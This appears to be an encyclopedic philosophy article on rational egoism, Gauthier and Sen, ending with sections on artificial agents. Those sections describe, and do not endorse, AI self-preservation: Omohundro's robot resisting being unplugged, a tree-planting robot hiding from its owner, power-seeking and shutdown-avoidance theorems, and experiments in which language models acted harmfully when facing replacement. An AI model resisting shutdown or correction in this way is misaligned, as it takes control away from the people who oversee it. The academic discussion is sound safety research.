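These replies show that the consequence is not absurd in every case, but Mintoff's objection still has some force. Unlike the man on the drug, who can't think straight, the man who pays for his lift may be thinking clearly, yet an egoist has to call him irrational for acting on the best character he could have had. The egoist can say, as Kate might, that an occasional irrational act is worth accepting for a larger benefit.

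### Gauthier's constrained maximization

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that it is rational to pay. In a Tanner Lecture, he described his project as developing moral theory "as part of the theory of rational choice". He gave his fullest argument in the book *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he compared two kinds of people. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever maximizes her own utility. A constrained maximizer does the same, except that she keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people she expects to keep them too.

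Gauthier's "utility" represents a person's considered preferences, but he thought most of his argument also applied to self-interest. A constrained maximizer does not have to care about the other person. She also does not let people take advantage of her, since she defects if she expects the other person to defect.

Suppose that Ruth and Omar can meet before the season and promise each other to take small catches, and that people can see whether someone is trustworthy. Gauthier's argument is then:

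1. If Ruth is a straightforward maximizer, Omar can see that she would break her promise, so he will not cooperate. She gets 1.
2. If Ruth and Omar are both constrained maximizers, they will both keep their promises. She gets 3.
3. So it is rational for Ruth to be a constrained maximizer.
4. If it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it.
5. So it is rational for Ruth to keep her promise, although she could get 5 by breaking it.

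According to MacIntosh in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier thought he had justified moral behavior by instrumental rationality alone. This conclusion is more surprising than the claim of many earlier philosophers that honesty is always the best policy, because Gauthier admits that keeping a promise can make a person worse off, and that the person may know this.

Ruth might do better still by only pretending to be trustworthy. Suppose that Omar is trustworthy and would see through her with probability q. If he saw through her, they would both defect and she would get 1. If he did not, she would get 5. Her expected welfare would be 1 × q + 5 × (1 − q) = 5 − 4q, which is less than 3 only if q is greater than 1/2. So with these payoffs it pays to be honest only if pretenders fail more than half the time. (This assumes that Omar would never mistake an honest person for a pretender.)

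In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier claimed that people are translucent, that is, others can often, but not always, tell what they are like. Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, notes that people who are good at pretending may not be translucent enough. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, says that Gauthier later gave up the claim that we could not deceive others, but that his argument still needs it.

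Darwall also points out that the instrumental theory may not need Gauthier's revision. If Ruth comes to have a strong enough preference for keeping her agreements, she will maximize her utility by keeping them, and anyone who can see this preference can trust her. But this solution isn't available to an egoist, because even if Ruth wants to keep her promise more than anything else, according to egoism she should break it if that would be better for her over her whole life.

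### Is it rational to act on a useful disposition?

*Bombs and Coconuts* mainly attacks the fourth step of Gauthier's argument. Parfit imagines a man and a woman on a desert island who can't deceive each other. The man has a bomb and always carries out his threats, even when this will be worse for him. By threatening to blow up the island, he can make the woman his slave. She can escape by becoming someone who always ignores threats, since there is no point in threatening such a person. She manages this, and it works. Then, in a careless moment, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut.

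If it is always rational to act on a disposition that one had good reason to acquire, she should refuse and die. Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion, but later said that people need not stick to a disposition if they learn that acquiring it has made their lives worse. Parfit then changed the example. Suppose ignoring threats once saved her life, so acquiring the disposition has been good for her overall. A rescue party has just landed, and she will soon be free if she gives up the coconut. Gauthier's revised view still implies that it is rational to let the bomb go off.

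Gauthier could say instead that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it is good for the agent. She could then hand over the coconut, but Ruth could also break her promise. Being trustworthy helped Ruth when she made the agreement with Omar. Once he has gone off to take his small catch, she would do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to take a large one.

| When it is rational to act on a disposition | The coconut | A promise one can safely break |
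|---|---|---|
| When one had good reason to acquire it | Refuse and die | Keep it |
| When acquiring it has made one's life better overall | Refuse and die, if it once saved one's life | Keep it |
| When having it now makes one's life better | Hand it over | Break it |

Gauthier needs a principle that requires people to hand over the coconut *and* keep the promise, and none of these does. Being trustworthy may remain useful if Ruth is negotiating another agreement at the time, but that won't always be the case.

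Parfit also returns to the man who took the drug. While insane, the man beats his children because he loves them, and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier said these acts were rational because they convinced the robber that threats were useless. Parfit therefore supposes the robber saw the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The mad acts then have only bad effects, but Gauthier's principle still implies they are rational, because they result from a useful state of mind.

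Darwall had suggested a way for Gauthier to avoid this result. On Darwall's reading, the argument is about the principles that would guide a fully rational person's choices, and a man on a drug isn't following any principle. This restriction is sensible, although Gauthier later accepted that the mad acts were rational. But it doesn't help with the coconut case, because "always ignore threats" is a principle someone could follow while thinking clearly.

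Another objection, which Parfit credits to Shelly Kagan, is that egoism cannot support Gauthier's view. Egoism implies that it is irrational for Ruth to keep her promise, and Gauthier's view implies that it is rational, so if egoism is true, Gauthier's view is false. If egoism is false, it doesn't matter that it would tell us to believe Gauthier's view. Gauthier might reply that we should believe his view because we would be better off if we did. But a useful belief can still be false, as it would be if a demon rewarded people for believing that only someone called Bertie in a pink bow tie could act rationally.

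Darwall thinks Gauthier can avoid Kagan's objection by starting with the rational person instead of the rational act. An act is then rational if it follows a principle that would guide a fully rational person, and we don't first need egoism to tell us which principle to adopt. But Gauthier holds that a person is fully rational if her dispositions maximize her utility. Darwall objects that if achieving this end makes a disposition rational, it is hard to see why it shouldn't also make an act rational, which would return us to straightforward maximization. Gauthier could avoid this by following Kant and describing the rational person without mentioning her utility, but he would no longer be deriving morality from self-interest.

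Gauthier gave another argument in a debate with the philosopher David Lewis about nuclear deterrence. Lewis held that it could be rational to intend to retaliate against an attack, since the intention might prevent one, but irrational to actually retaliate. Gauthier answered that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. Parfit replies that such a policy requires only the intention or disposition. Omar is persuaded to cooperate because Ruth is trustworthy when they make their agreement, and her small catch is only an unwelcome side effect. Parfit's reply seems right if only self-interest matters. Someone who thinks Ruth owes Omar something for keeping his side of the bargain will disagree, but that debt is a reason to keep her promise whether or not being trustworthy is good for her.

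### Self-interest as an aim and as a standard

Darwall compares Parfit's defense of egoism to the way many philosophers defend the view that the right act is the one with the best results. People who always try to produce the best results may miss out on love and friendship, which are among the best results. John Stuart Mill had already complained that critics of utilitarianism "confound the rule of action with the motive of it". Similarly, an egoist can use self-interest as the standard for judging acts without thinking that people should always aim at it.

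The examples give egoists good reason to want things other than their own welfare. Kate is better off because she cares about her books, and the man in the desert would have been better off if he had cared about keeping his word. But both claims are about what is good for the person concerned, so an egoist can accept them without giving up the standard of self-interest.

Kravinsky said only the thought of doing good in his sister's name had pulled him out of his depression. If so, an egoist could approve of his becoming someone who wanted to help strangers. The egoist would still call the donation irrational if, even with that desire, Kravinsky would have been better off keeping his kidney. Anyone who thinks it was rational even then needs a reason that doesn't depend on his welfare, such as the fact that someone else needed the kidney more.

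## Sen on sympathy, commitment and acting on goals that are not one's own

Two people who fish the same lake will both take small catches if they care enough about each other's welfare. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thinks that people also cooperate for reasons unrelated to their own welfare, however broadly we define it. He later added that they sometimes act on goals that are not their own. If so, this is a problem for the instrumental theory as well as for rational egoism, because the instrumental theory judges an action by how well it serves the agent's own goals.

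### Choice, preference and welfare

In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) criticized economists for inferring preference from choice and welfare from preference. Suppose a shopper takes a blue shirt when she could have had a green one. Many economists would infer that she prefers the blue shirt, and then that she is better off with it. The second inference is easy to miss because "utility" can mean either preference or welfare. If both inferences were always correct, nobody could choose what was worse for them except by mistake.

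In *Commitment as Motivation*, Cudd describes an example that Sen uses to argue against inferring preferences from choices. People take turns picking fruit from a basket that holds several apples and only one mango. A guest who likes mangoes takes the mango if she is the last to pick. If someone else still has to pick, she takes an apple because she doesn't want to deprive that person or look greedy. An observer who records only which fruit she takes will conclude that she prefers mangoes to apples and also apples to mangoes. Like Maurice, who thought it cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering, she has a reason that the observer left out. Sen concludes that economists can't replace people's motives with a record of their choices.

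The inference from preference to welfare fails for a different reason. Even if we know exactly what someone prefers and why, they may prefer it for reasons that have nothing to do with their own good.

### Sympathy and commitment

Sen distinguishes two ways in which concern for others can affect what people do. Sympathy is concern that works by raising or lowering one's own welfare, and commitment is acting for a reason other than one's own welfare. A man who feels sick when he hears about torture is showing sympathy, while one who feels no worse off but thinks torture is wrong and is ready to help stop it is showing commitment. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) quotes Sen as saying that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare".

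An example with invented numbers shows how a person's choices can differ from what is best for his own welfare. Suppose that two men can each give money to a campaign against torture that has a 50% chance of success, and that giving would lower each man's welfare by 2 units. The first man can't sleep because of what he has read, and success would be worth 5 units to him. His expected gain from giving is 0.5 × 5 − 2 = 0.5. The second man sleeps well, so he would lose 2 units whether or not the campaign succeeded. If both give, an economist who infers that giving was better for them is right about the first man and wrong about the second. If the chance of success fell to 30%, giving would lower the first man's welfare by 0.5 units on average, so he would stop if he cared only about his sleep, while the second man might still give.

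Sen wrote that behavior based on sympathy is "in an important sense egoistic", since people who are pained by others' pain may help themselves by helping others. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen’s concept of sympathy*, argues that they need not be aiming at their own welfare. Sympathy can be just a feeling, as when a woman is glad that a surgeon has cured her friend. When sympathy leads someone to help, feeling better may be their aim or only a result of helping. Both cases fit Sen's definition of sympathy. But Batson's experiments suggest that people often help without aiming to feel better, so "egoistic" is a misleading word for sympathy in general.

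An act can make someone feel better and still be a case of commitment. Suppose the man who can't sleep would have given to the campaign even if he had slept well. According to Peacock, whether an act is committed depends on the reason for it, not on its expected effect on the agent's welfare. So commitment doesn't always involve a sacrifice, though sacrifices make it easier to recognize. It doesn't have to be admirable either. Cudd points out that people give up their own interests out of loyalty to a group whose cause may be bad.

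### The two apples

Sen illustrates the distinction in *Rational Fools* with a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy complains that this is unfair, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first boy says he would of course have taken the small one. The second replies that the first boy has nothing to complain about, because he got the small apple.

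Sen thinks this reply would be fair if the first boy had been moved by sympathy. Suppose the first boy gets 4 units of welfare from eating the large apple and 2 from the small one, while the second boy, who is hungrier, gets 6 and 2. Suppose also that the first boy gains 0.75 units for each unit the second boy gets.

| | First boy eats the small apple | First boy eats the large apple |
|---|---|---|
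| His welfare if he feels sympathy | 2 + 0.75 × 6 = 6.5 | 4 + 0.75 × 2 = 5.5 |
| His welfare if he does not | 2 | 4 |

If the angry boy felt sympathy, he would be better off with the small apple and would lose nothing when the other boy took the large one. If he felt none, he would have taken the small apple only because he thought that whoever chooses should leave the better one. He presumably expected the other boy to follow the same rule, which would have left him with 4 units instead of 2. His anger therefore suggests that he would have acted from commitment.

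The first boy's anger does not prove what his motive was. He might have been happy, out of sympathy, for his friend to have the large apple and still have disliked the way his friend grabbed it. Or he may have selfishly wanted credit for his generosity and lost the chance to earn it. But he called the choice unfair, as people usually do when someone has broken a rule. *Sen's Apples* uses the story to explain one kind of commitment, giving up some benefit to oneself to follow a social norm.

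### Three assumptions about self-interest

In the 1980s, Sen divided the economists' idea of self-interest into three assumptions. For each assumption, the table gives an example that violates it while keeping the other two as far as possible.

| Assumption | What it says | An example that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-centered welfare | A person's welfare depends only on his or her own situation | A man can't sleep because of reports of torture, and gives to a campaign in order to sleep better |
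| Self-welfare goal | A person's only goal is his or her own welfare | A woman spends her savings on a stranger's treatment, though her own welfare doesn't depend on whether he recovers |
| Self-goal choice | A person makes every choice in pursuit of his or her own goals | A pianist, Nora, wants only to enjoy her evening, but stops playing because her neighbor has asked for quiet |

The man who can't sleep is pursuing his own welfare, even though other people's suffering affects it. According to Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, the economist Gary Becker and others have extended economic theory to include people like him. They dropped the assumption of self-centered welfare but kept the other two.

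The woman who pays for the stranger's treatment fits the assumption of self-centered welfare, but she breaks the assumption of self-welfare goal because the stranger's recovery is one of her goals. Kravinsky also broke the second assumption if he wanted the recipient of his kidney to live, and didn't only want to feel good about donating it.

The instrumental theory doesn't require either of these assumptions, since welfare doesn't appear in the axioms of decision theory. But the theory does seem to require self-goal choice. If an action is rational when it best serves the agent's goals, it is hard to see how an action that doesn't serve them could be rational.

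Nora is meant to be a case of this kind. Her neighbor wants quiet to watch a quiz show, which she considers a waste of his time. She stops playing because he has plans for the evening too, and she doesn't think hers should always come first. She isn't fond of him, doesn't need his goodwill, and would not have felt guilty about continuing.

Osmani says that only commitment can limit the pursuit of one's own goals, which is right as long as we don't confuse a person's goals with her welfare. The woman who pays for the treatment is committed in Sen's original sense, because she acts for a reason other than her own welfare, but she doesn't limit the pursuit of her goals. If Sen is right about cases like Nora's, her commitment is stronger because it does limit that pursuit.

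### Acting as if one had other preferences

Sen's main example of the stronger kind is cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Ruth, who fishes the lake with Omar, ranks the results by her own catch, so taking a large catch is better by her ranking whatever he does. Sen suggests that she might act as if she had a different ranking, one that puts small catches for both of them first. If Omar does the same, each gets 3 units instead of 1.

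Ruth could choose between these rankings by forming what Sen calls a meta-ranking, a ranking of the rankings themselves. She might think it morally best to put Omar's catch first, next best to want to cooperate if he does, and worst to care only about her own catch. According to Sen, someone with only one ranking for all purposes cannot express such judgments. He describes the economists' ideal agent as a "rational fool decked in the glory of his one all-purpose preference ordering".

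Acting as if one had a preference is different from having it. If Ruth comes to prefer cooperating, she has changed her goals and pursues the new ones in the ordinary way. If she still ranks the results by the size of her own catch but takes a small one, she seems to be acting on goals she doesn't have.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson complained that Sen gave no theory of rationality on which this makes sense. Cudd answers that people in Ruth's position do better by their own ranking if they act as if they had a different one. That is true of Ruth and Omar together, but it doesn't give Ruth a reason to act that way. As Parfit's egoists pointed out, each cooperator would have done even better by defecting.

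Sen's answer is unclear. He told Anderson that she had misunderstood how far he thought the theory of maximization could extend. But in 1986 he had written that a reflective choice doesn't have to maximize any particular thing. On that view, a rational person rules out the options she decides, on reflection, not to choose, so Ruth could rule out the large catch. This allows committed action to be rational, but it doesn't explain why ruling out the large catch is reasonable.

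### Pettit's objection

The philosopher Philip Pettit accepts that commitment can modify a person's goals, as it does when someone learns what other people want and comes to want it too. He objects to the idea that commitment can displace the agent's goals, so that she acts on someone else's goals without making them her own. As applied to Nora, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When people act intentionally, they act in order to achieve some goal.
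2. If Nora stops playing so that her neighbor can watch his show, his watching the show has become something she acts to achieve.
3. Whatever a person intentionally acts to achieve is one of that person's goals.
4. So Nora is acting on her own goal after all, even if she got it from him.

Someone who rejects the conclusion seems to need an account of how the neighbor's goal could move Nora without becoming hers. If it moved her the way a hypnotist's command would, her stopping would hardly be her own action. Cudd presents this as a dilemma in which either the goal comes from outside the agent and the behavior isn't really hers, or she has adopted the goal and it no longer displaces her own.

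Schmid (2005), in *Beyond Self-Goal Choice*, defends Sen by appealing to shared goals. When four musicians play a quartet, their goal is to play it well together, and no player has that goal simply as an individual. Peter and Schmid (2005) write in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* that, on Schmid's view, Sen's claim makes perfect sense when the goals are collective. But each musician presumably shares the goal, so it is at least partly her own, and Pettit can accept that. Schmid's defense also doesn't cover Nora and her neighbor, who are not doing anything together.

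Cudd proposes to widen the idea of an agent. In her example, a student named Anil picks a mango. He might do it to impress his girlfriend with his authentic Indian cooking, which would be a goal of his own, or out of habit, because people cook that way where he comes from. Cudd counts the habitual choice as his action too, since he is responding to a norm he has absorbed, even if he isn't thinking about it. This is plausible for habits, but Nora does think about her neighbor's request, as do most of the people whose commitments Sen wants to call rational. Sen defines rationality as subjecting one's choices, goals and values to reasoned scrutiny, and people don't scrutinize a habit they haven't noticed.

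### Restraint without a new goal

The best reply to Pettit is to deny that Nora acts to achieve her neighbor's goal. Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, argues that people can follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even when those goals include concern for others. Living in a society gives them reasons to take other people's goals into account. A person may therefore hold back from pursuing her own goals to leave room for someone else's. Nora leaves her neighbor free to watch his show without trying to get him to watch it.

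We could tell the difference from what else she did. If she wanted him to see the show, we would expect her to remind him when it started, or to lend him her television if his broke. If she does neither, and doesn't care when he falls asleep halfway through, his seeing it was probably not her goal, and she was only trying not to disturb him with her piano. Similarly, a chess player who wants to win doesn't move her rook diagonally, but she doesn't usually treat obeying the rules as a second goal to weigh against winning.

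Pettit's defenders can suggest a narrower goal, such as disturbing the neighbor as little as possible, which also yields a prediction. Suppose Nora has to finish a recording by midnight, and playing for one minute now would save her an hour of playing later, when he will still be watching. If her goal were to minimize the disturbance, she would play now, but she might refuse because he has just asked her not to. Pettit's defenders could then say that her goal is to respect his request at this moment, a goal that fits everything she does.

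If any consideration that leads a person to act counts as one of her goals, no intentional action could violate the assumption of self-goal choice, because some goal will always fit. Broome had a similar worry about consistency, that any series of choices could be made consistent under some description of the outcomes.

### Hausman's total rankings

The philosopher Daniel Hausman has a simpler way to fit commitment into the theory of rational choice. As Peter and Schmid explain, he thinks economists should use "preference" to mean a person's ranking of the options, all things considered. Commitments then help determine the ranking, along with self-interest and sympathy. If Nora weighs her music against her neighbor's request and decides it is better to stop, then on this definition she prefers to stop.

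Hausman's definition avoids the view that Sen attacked because it separates preference from both welfare and choice. Nora's total ranking implies nothing about whether stopping is good for her, and she could decide that stopping is best and still go on playing out of weakness of will. So Hausman can accept most of what Sen said in 1977 about choice and welfare. He denies only that commitment leads people to act against their preferences. If Ruth takes a small catch because she thinks she ought to, then cooperating ranks first for her, and the numbers in the dilemma represent her welfare, not her preferences.

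A single ranking can reflect the difference between sympathy and commitment if it covers enough options, despite Sen's complaint that one ranking is not enough. The two men who give to the campaign against torture both rank giving above not giving, although one wants to sleep and the other thinks torture is wrong. Their rankings differ once we add the option of taking a harmless pill that would stop them from being upset. The man who cares only about sleep would take the pill and keep his money, while the other would still give. A ranking still doesn't explain this difference, and Hausman would look for the explanation in what produced the ranking.

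A total ranking takes everything into account, but it may still have gaps. Nora might be unable to say whether her music matters more than, less than or as much as her neighbor's request. Osmani explains that Sen requires a rational person only to choose an option that is not ranked below any other, since a best option may not exist in such cases. Nora could therefore rationally either stop or play on. Hausman could say the same, since most decision theorists allow preferences to have gaps.

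### Facts, words and rationality

Sen and his critics agree about most of the facts. Peter and Schmid say that Pettit and Hausman both accept that commitment is an important kind of human action that economists have neglected. They could also agree with Sen about whether Nora would lend her neighbor a television. Such facts matter to whether a person has adopted someone else's goal or is only making room for it, but they would not settle whether to call Nora's restraint a goal.

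That question is mostly about what "goal" means. In a narrow sense, a person's goals are the results she is trying to achieve, and self-goal choice is false if anyone ever keeps a rule that gets in the way of those results. In a broad sense, her goals include whatever she acts for on reflection, which makes self-goal choice true by definition. The argument that informed people always do what is best for them had a similar problem with the word "want".

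If "goal" has the narrow sense, the instrumental theory implies that Nora acts irrationally when she stops playing, because stopping serves none of her goals. This is hard to believe, since she knows the facts, has thought about them and will have no regrets. Defenders of the theory should therefore use the broad sense or Hausman's total rankings, on which Nora does nothing irrational. But the theory then requires only that she act on whatever weight she gives her neighbor's request, and leaves open whether she should give it any.

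Sen does disagree with the instrumental theory about rationality itself, because he thinks reason can assess goals and commitments as well as the means of fulfilling them. Suppose a gang member stays silent and goes to prison to protect the others, whose safety he ranks above everything else after considering all the facts. According to the instrumental theory, he has made no mistake if his silence does protect them. Sen can still ask whether the man's loyalty would survive reasoned scrutiny, and neither Pettit's argument about goals nor Hausman's definition of preference gives any reason not to.

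## Artificial agents: self-preservation without self-interest

The instrumental theory also applies to agents that may have no good of their own. An artificial agent is a machine or program that chooses actions to achieve an objective, such as winning games of chess. AI theorists call it rational when it pursues its objective efficiently, whatever the objective is. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes that such agents maximize expected utility, and points out that this is compatible with any ranking of outcomes. An artificial agent "prefers" one outcome to another only in the sense that it ranks the first higher and acts accordingly, whether or not it feels anything.

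People give artificial agents their objectives. In many recent systems, a user describes a task in ordinary language, a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text) makes a plan, and the system carries it out. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, compares AI systems to a bed. In Aristotle's philosophy, an oak grows and reproduces because of its own nature, but a bed is for sleeping in only because people make and use it for that. The comparison shows that an artificial agent's goals need not concern its own good, but it doesn't rule out goals that do. For example, engineers could build a robot whose only goal was to keep itself running.

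### Intelligence and final goals

Nick Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means, so a machine could be extremely intelligent and use all its skill to count grains of sand or make paperclips.

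The thesis has a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about which agents are possible, so it doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely or that engineers can easily give a machine the goal they intend.

Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act would support the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. He mentions Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. Bostrom takes no side on whether the man is irrational, because the man could be a brilliant planner either way. Similarly, there may be moral facts that would move any fully rational agent, but an agent could be very good at choosing means without being able to grasp them. So Bostrom can accept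 Sen's view that reason can assess goals. He claims only that an agent whose goals would fail that assessment might still be very good at achieving them.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) objects that intelligence can't work without values. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, far too many for any computer to examine. Real life has even more possibilities, so an intelligent agent needs a sense of what is relevant, which Heylighen thinks values provide. Language models pick up human values from the same texts that give them their knowledge. He says that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest using people as raw material.

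This is a good reason to expect language models to absorb many ordinary human values, but a weaker objection to Bostrom, because a sense of relevance can serve a strange goal as well as a decent one. Chess programs can't examine every sequence of moves either, but they beat the best human players by concentrating on the moves most likely to help them win.

### Why survival serves almost any goal

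The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in a 2008 talk, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), that even a robot built to play chess would resist attempts to turn it off. He restated the argument in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). It goes roughly like this:

1. The robot's utility depends only on how many games it wins against good players.
2. If someone unplugs it, it will win no more games.
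3. So it expects more utility if it stays plugged in.
4. So it acquires the instrumental goal of preventing people from unplugging it.

If the robot expects someone to keep trying to turn it off, stopping that person permanently may have an even higher expected utility. Its utility function counts games of chess and gives no weight to anyone's life or to the robot's own existence, so the robot isn't selfish in the way that a person who killed to stay alive would be.

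Bostrom states the point more generally. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it is still around, so it has an instrumental reason to survive even if it places no final value on survival. This reason can run out. A robot that wants only to win the current game has no reason to stay plugged in once the game is over. (Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and says that an agent will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have an instrumental reason to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.)

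An artificial agent may have more reason to preserve its goal than to preserve itself. Omohundro expects the chess robot to resist a programmer who wants it to play checkers too, since it would then play less chess. Bostrom considers preserving final goals even more fundamental than survival for software agents, which can switch bodies or make exact copies of themselves. Losing one copy matters less if the others go on pursuing the same goal.

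Sometimes an agent has reason to change its goals. Bostrom suggests that it might adopt the final goal of keeping its agreements, and let others check that it had done so, to win their trust. The man stranded in Parfit's desert would have got home if he could have done this. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals at all. Part of the appeal of this view is that if the robot stops caring about chess at noon, it will win fewer games, but it won't be failing at any goal it has that afternoon.

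### When the same goal favors destruction

An agent that values survival only as a means will give it up when something else serves its goal better. Suppose that a robot's utility is the number of trees that anyone plants on a certain hillside from now on. The robot will plant 1,000 if it keeps working, and nobody will plant any if it is scrapped. Its owner plans to scrap it tonight, and it can either let him or hide. Hiding works 90% of the time, and if the owner finds the robot, he will scrap it. Hiding has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 and giving itself up has a utility of 0, so the robot hides.

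Now suppose a dealer offers the owner a newer machine in exchange for the robot, which the dealer will crush. The offer ends tonight, so the owner will miss it if the robot hides. The new machine could plant 1,500 trees, and the robot estimates an 80% chance that the owner will use it for that. Giving itself up has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1,500 = 1,200, so the robot lets the dealer crush it. It still has the same final goal and is still indifferent to its own survival.

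| Situation | Expected utility of giving itself up | Expected utility of hiding | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new machine | 0 | 900 | Hides |
| New machine, 80% likely to plant trees | 1,200 | 900 | Gives itself up |
| New machine, 50% likely to plant trees | 750 | 900 | Hides |
| New machine, 80% likely to plant trees, but the robot's goal counts only trees that it plants itself | 0 | 900 | Hides |

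If q is the probability that the new machine will plant trees, the robot gives itself up when 1,500q > 900, or q > 0.6. Omohundro thinks this kind of doubt will usually lead even agents with many copies to try to preserve themselves, since each is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes a case like the one in the second row, in which a less capable AI destroys itself so that a more capable one with the same goal can take over.

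The last row shows that the exact wording of the goal matters. A robot that counts only the trees it plants itself has a goal that refers to itself, so a replacement robot could not achieve that goal in its place. But it has no final goal of surviving or of being well off, and it would let the dealer crush it once it had planted its last tree.

A robot that also wanted to survive for its own sake would sometimes choose differently. Suppose that surviving was worth as much to it as 400 trees. With the new machine 80% likely to plant trees, hiding would have an expected utility of 0.9 × (1,000 + 400) = 1,260, compared with 1,200 for giving itself up. The robot would hide, even though it expected 300 fewer trees to be planted as a result.

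### Agents whose goal is to shut down

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building AIs whose only final goal is to shut down. In their example, engineers worry that an AI might learn to hack. They give it the goal of pressing a shutdown button and keep the button in a safe, which it could open by cracking cryptographic codes. They also offer it access to the safe in exchange for doing useful tasks. As long as the AI can't hack, its best way to reach the button is to do the work, so it has an instrumental reason to stay on for a while. If it learns to hack, it will open the safe and shut itself down instead of harming anyone, and the engineers will find out that it has acquired a dangerous ability.

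This plan and the objections to it rely on the same reasoning as Omohundro's argument about the chess robot. An AI that wants to shut down might manipulate people into shutting it down, though Goldstein and Robinson think they can answer this worry. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) develops a similar proposal and adds that the AI must not shut itself down by blowing up the world, or first create other powerful AIs to make sure that it shuts down.

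Another danger is that the AI comes to value means for their own sake, like a miser who first wants money for what it can buy and later wants only the money. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose designer wants it to shut down. If the agent confuses steps toward shutting down with the goal itself, it will gain from each step and may stay on indefinitely to keep taking them.

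Many engineers would prefer an agent that does its job and leaves the shutdown button alone. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems that suggest why this is difficult. Agents that meet some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, even when doing so hinders their other goals. The tree-planting robot illustrates part of the difficulty. It is indifferent to its own survival, but it is rarely indifferent to the button, because pressing the button nearly always affects how many trees get planted.

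### How general is the prediction?

An agent's goal determines whether it protects itself, but we may not know the goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) considers agents with random final desires and finds that instrumental rationality makes them somewhat more likely to preserve their desires and to choose what leaves less to chance. He finds it less clear whether they will try to keep their options open. An act that leaves more choices for later fits into more possible plans, which makes agents more likely to choose it, but it also leaves more to chance, which makes them less likely to. Survival usually keeps options open, so both effects may apply to it.

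Tarsney's result is more favorable to the prediction that agents will protect themselves. He also assumes random goals, with three conditions: no outcome is more likely than another to rank highly, no ranking is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent between all the outcomes. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, but a surviving agent could presumably get the same result by doing nothing, and it usually has other options too.

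Suppose a garden will turn out red, white or yellow, each with probability 1/3 if the agent no longer exists. If the agent survives, it can raise the probability of red to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. An agent that likes red more than the average of the other two will prefer to survive. Any other agent will be indifferent to surviving, since it can leave the garden alone. So an agent with random goals that decides ties by tossing a coin is more likely than not to choose survival.

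If the agent can do the same for whichever color it likes, the prediction is much stronger. Let a be the utility of its favorite color and b and c the utilities of the others. Surviving and promoting its favorite then raises its expected utility by

(a/2 + b/4 + c/4) − (a + b + c)/3 = (2a − b − c)/12

which is greater than 0 unless all three colors are equally good. Such an agent will almost certainly choose to survive, and it will accept at least a small risk or cost to do so.

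Tarsney recognizes that this is somewhat idealized. For example, an AI that wants to shut down can't get what it wants by staying on and doing nothing, because being on is part of what it wants to avoid. Surviving may also require an agent to give up other options, leaving it with more power in one respect and less in another.

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by how much power they give can predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes. Veto power lets it rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Boosting power lets it raise the probability of any one to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each.

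| Agent | Expected utility with veto power | Expected utility with boosting power |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

We can't predict which kind of power an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney concludes that the general claim about power is partly true but may not help us predict much. The claim is more useful if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, since the ability to bring about almost any outcome serves almost any goal. It is less useful in a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky. He also says he has given no argument for treating the goals of real AI systems as random. Their developers may give them goals that make them unlikely to seek power.

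Heylighen objects that real intelligent agents have no single overriding goal from which their instrumental goals could follow. Living things have many values that keep each other in check. For example, a person who wants to lose weight may eat freely when she is hungry and remember that goal when she is less hungry. Language models learn from texts by people with all sorts of values, so they too respond differently in different contexts. Heylighen adds that an agent could never remove every obstacle to its goal. A paperclip maker, for instance, would have to deal with hurricanes, termites, software bugs and endless other problems.

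This makes Omohundro's chess robot a poor model of current AI systems, but an agent with ten goals that extend into the future may have ten reasons to survive. It also doesn't have to remove every obstacle to its goals to stop one person from unplugging it. Having many goals makes more difference if some of them count against resisting shutdown. A robot that wanted to plant trees and also to do what its owner asked might let him scrap it even if he had no replacement for it.

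### Experiments with language models

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied what leads language models to act against the people they work for. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), it placed models in fictional companies and separately varied whether a model's goal conflicted with the company's and whether the company was about to replace the model. Either alone could be enough to lead some models to act harmfully.

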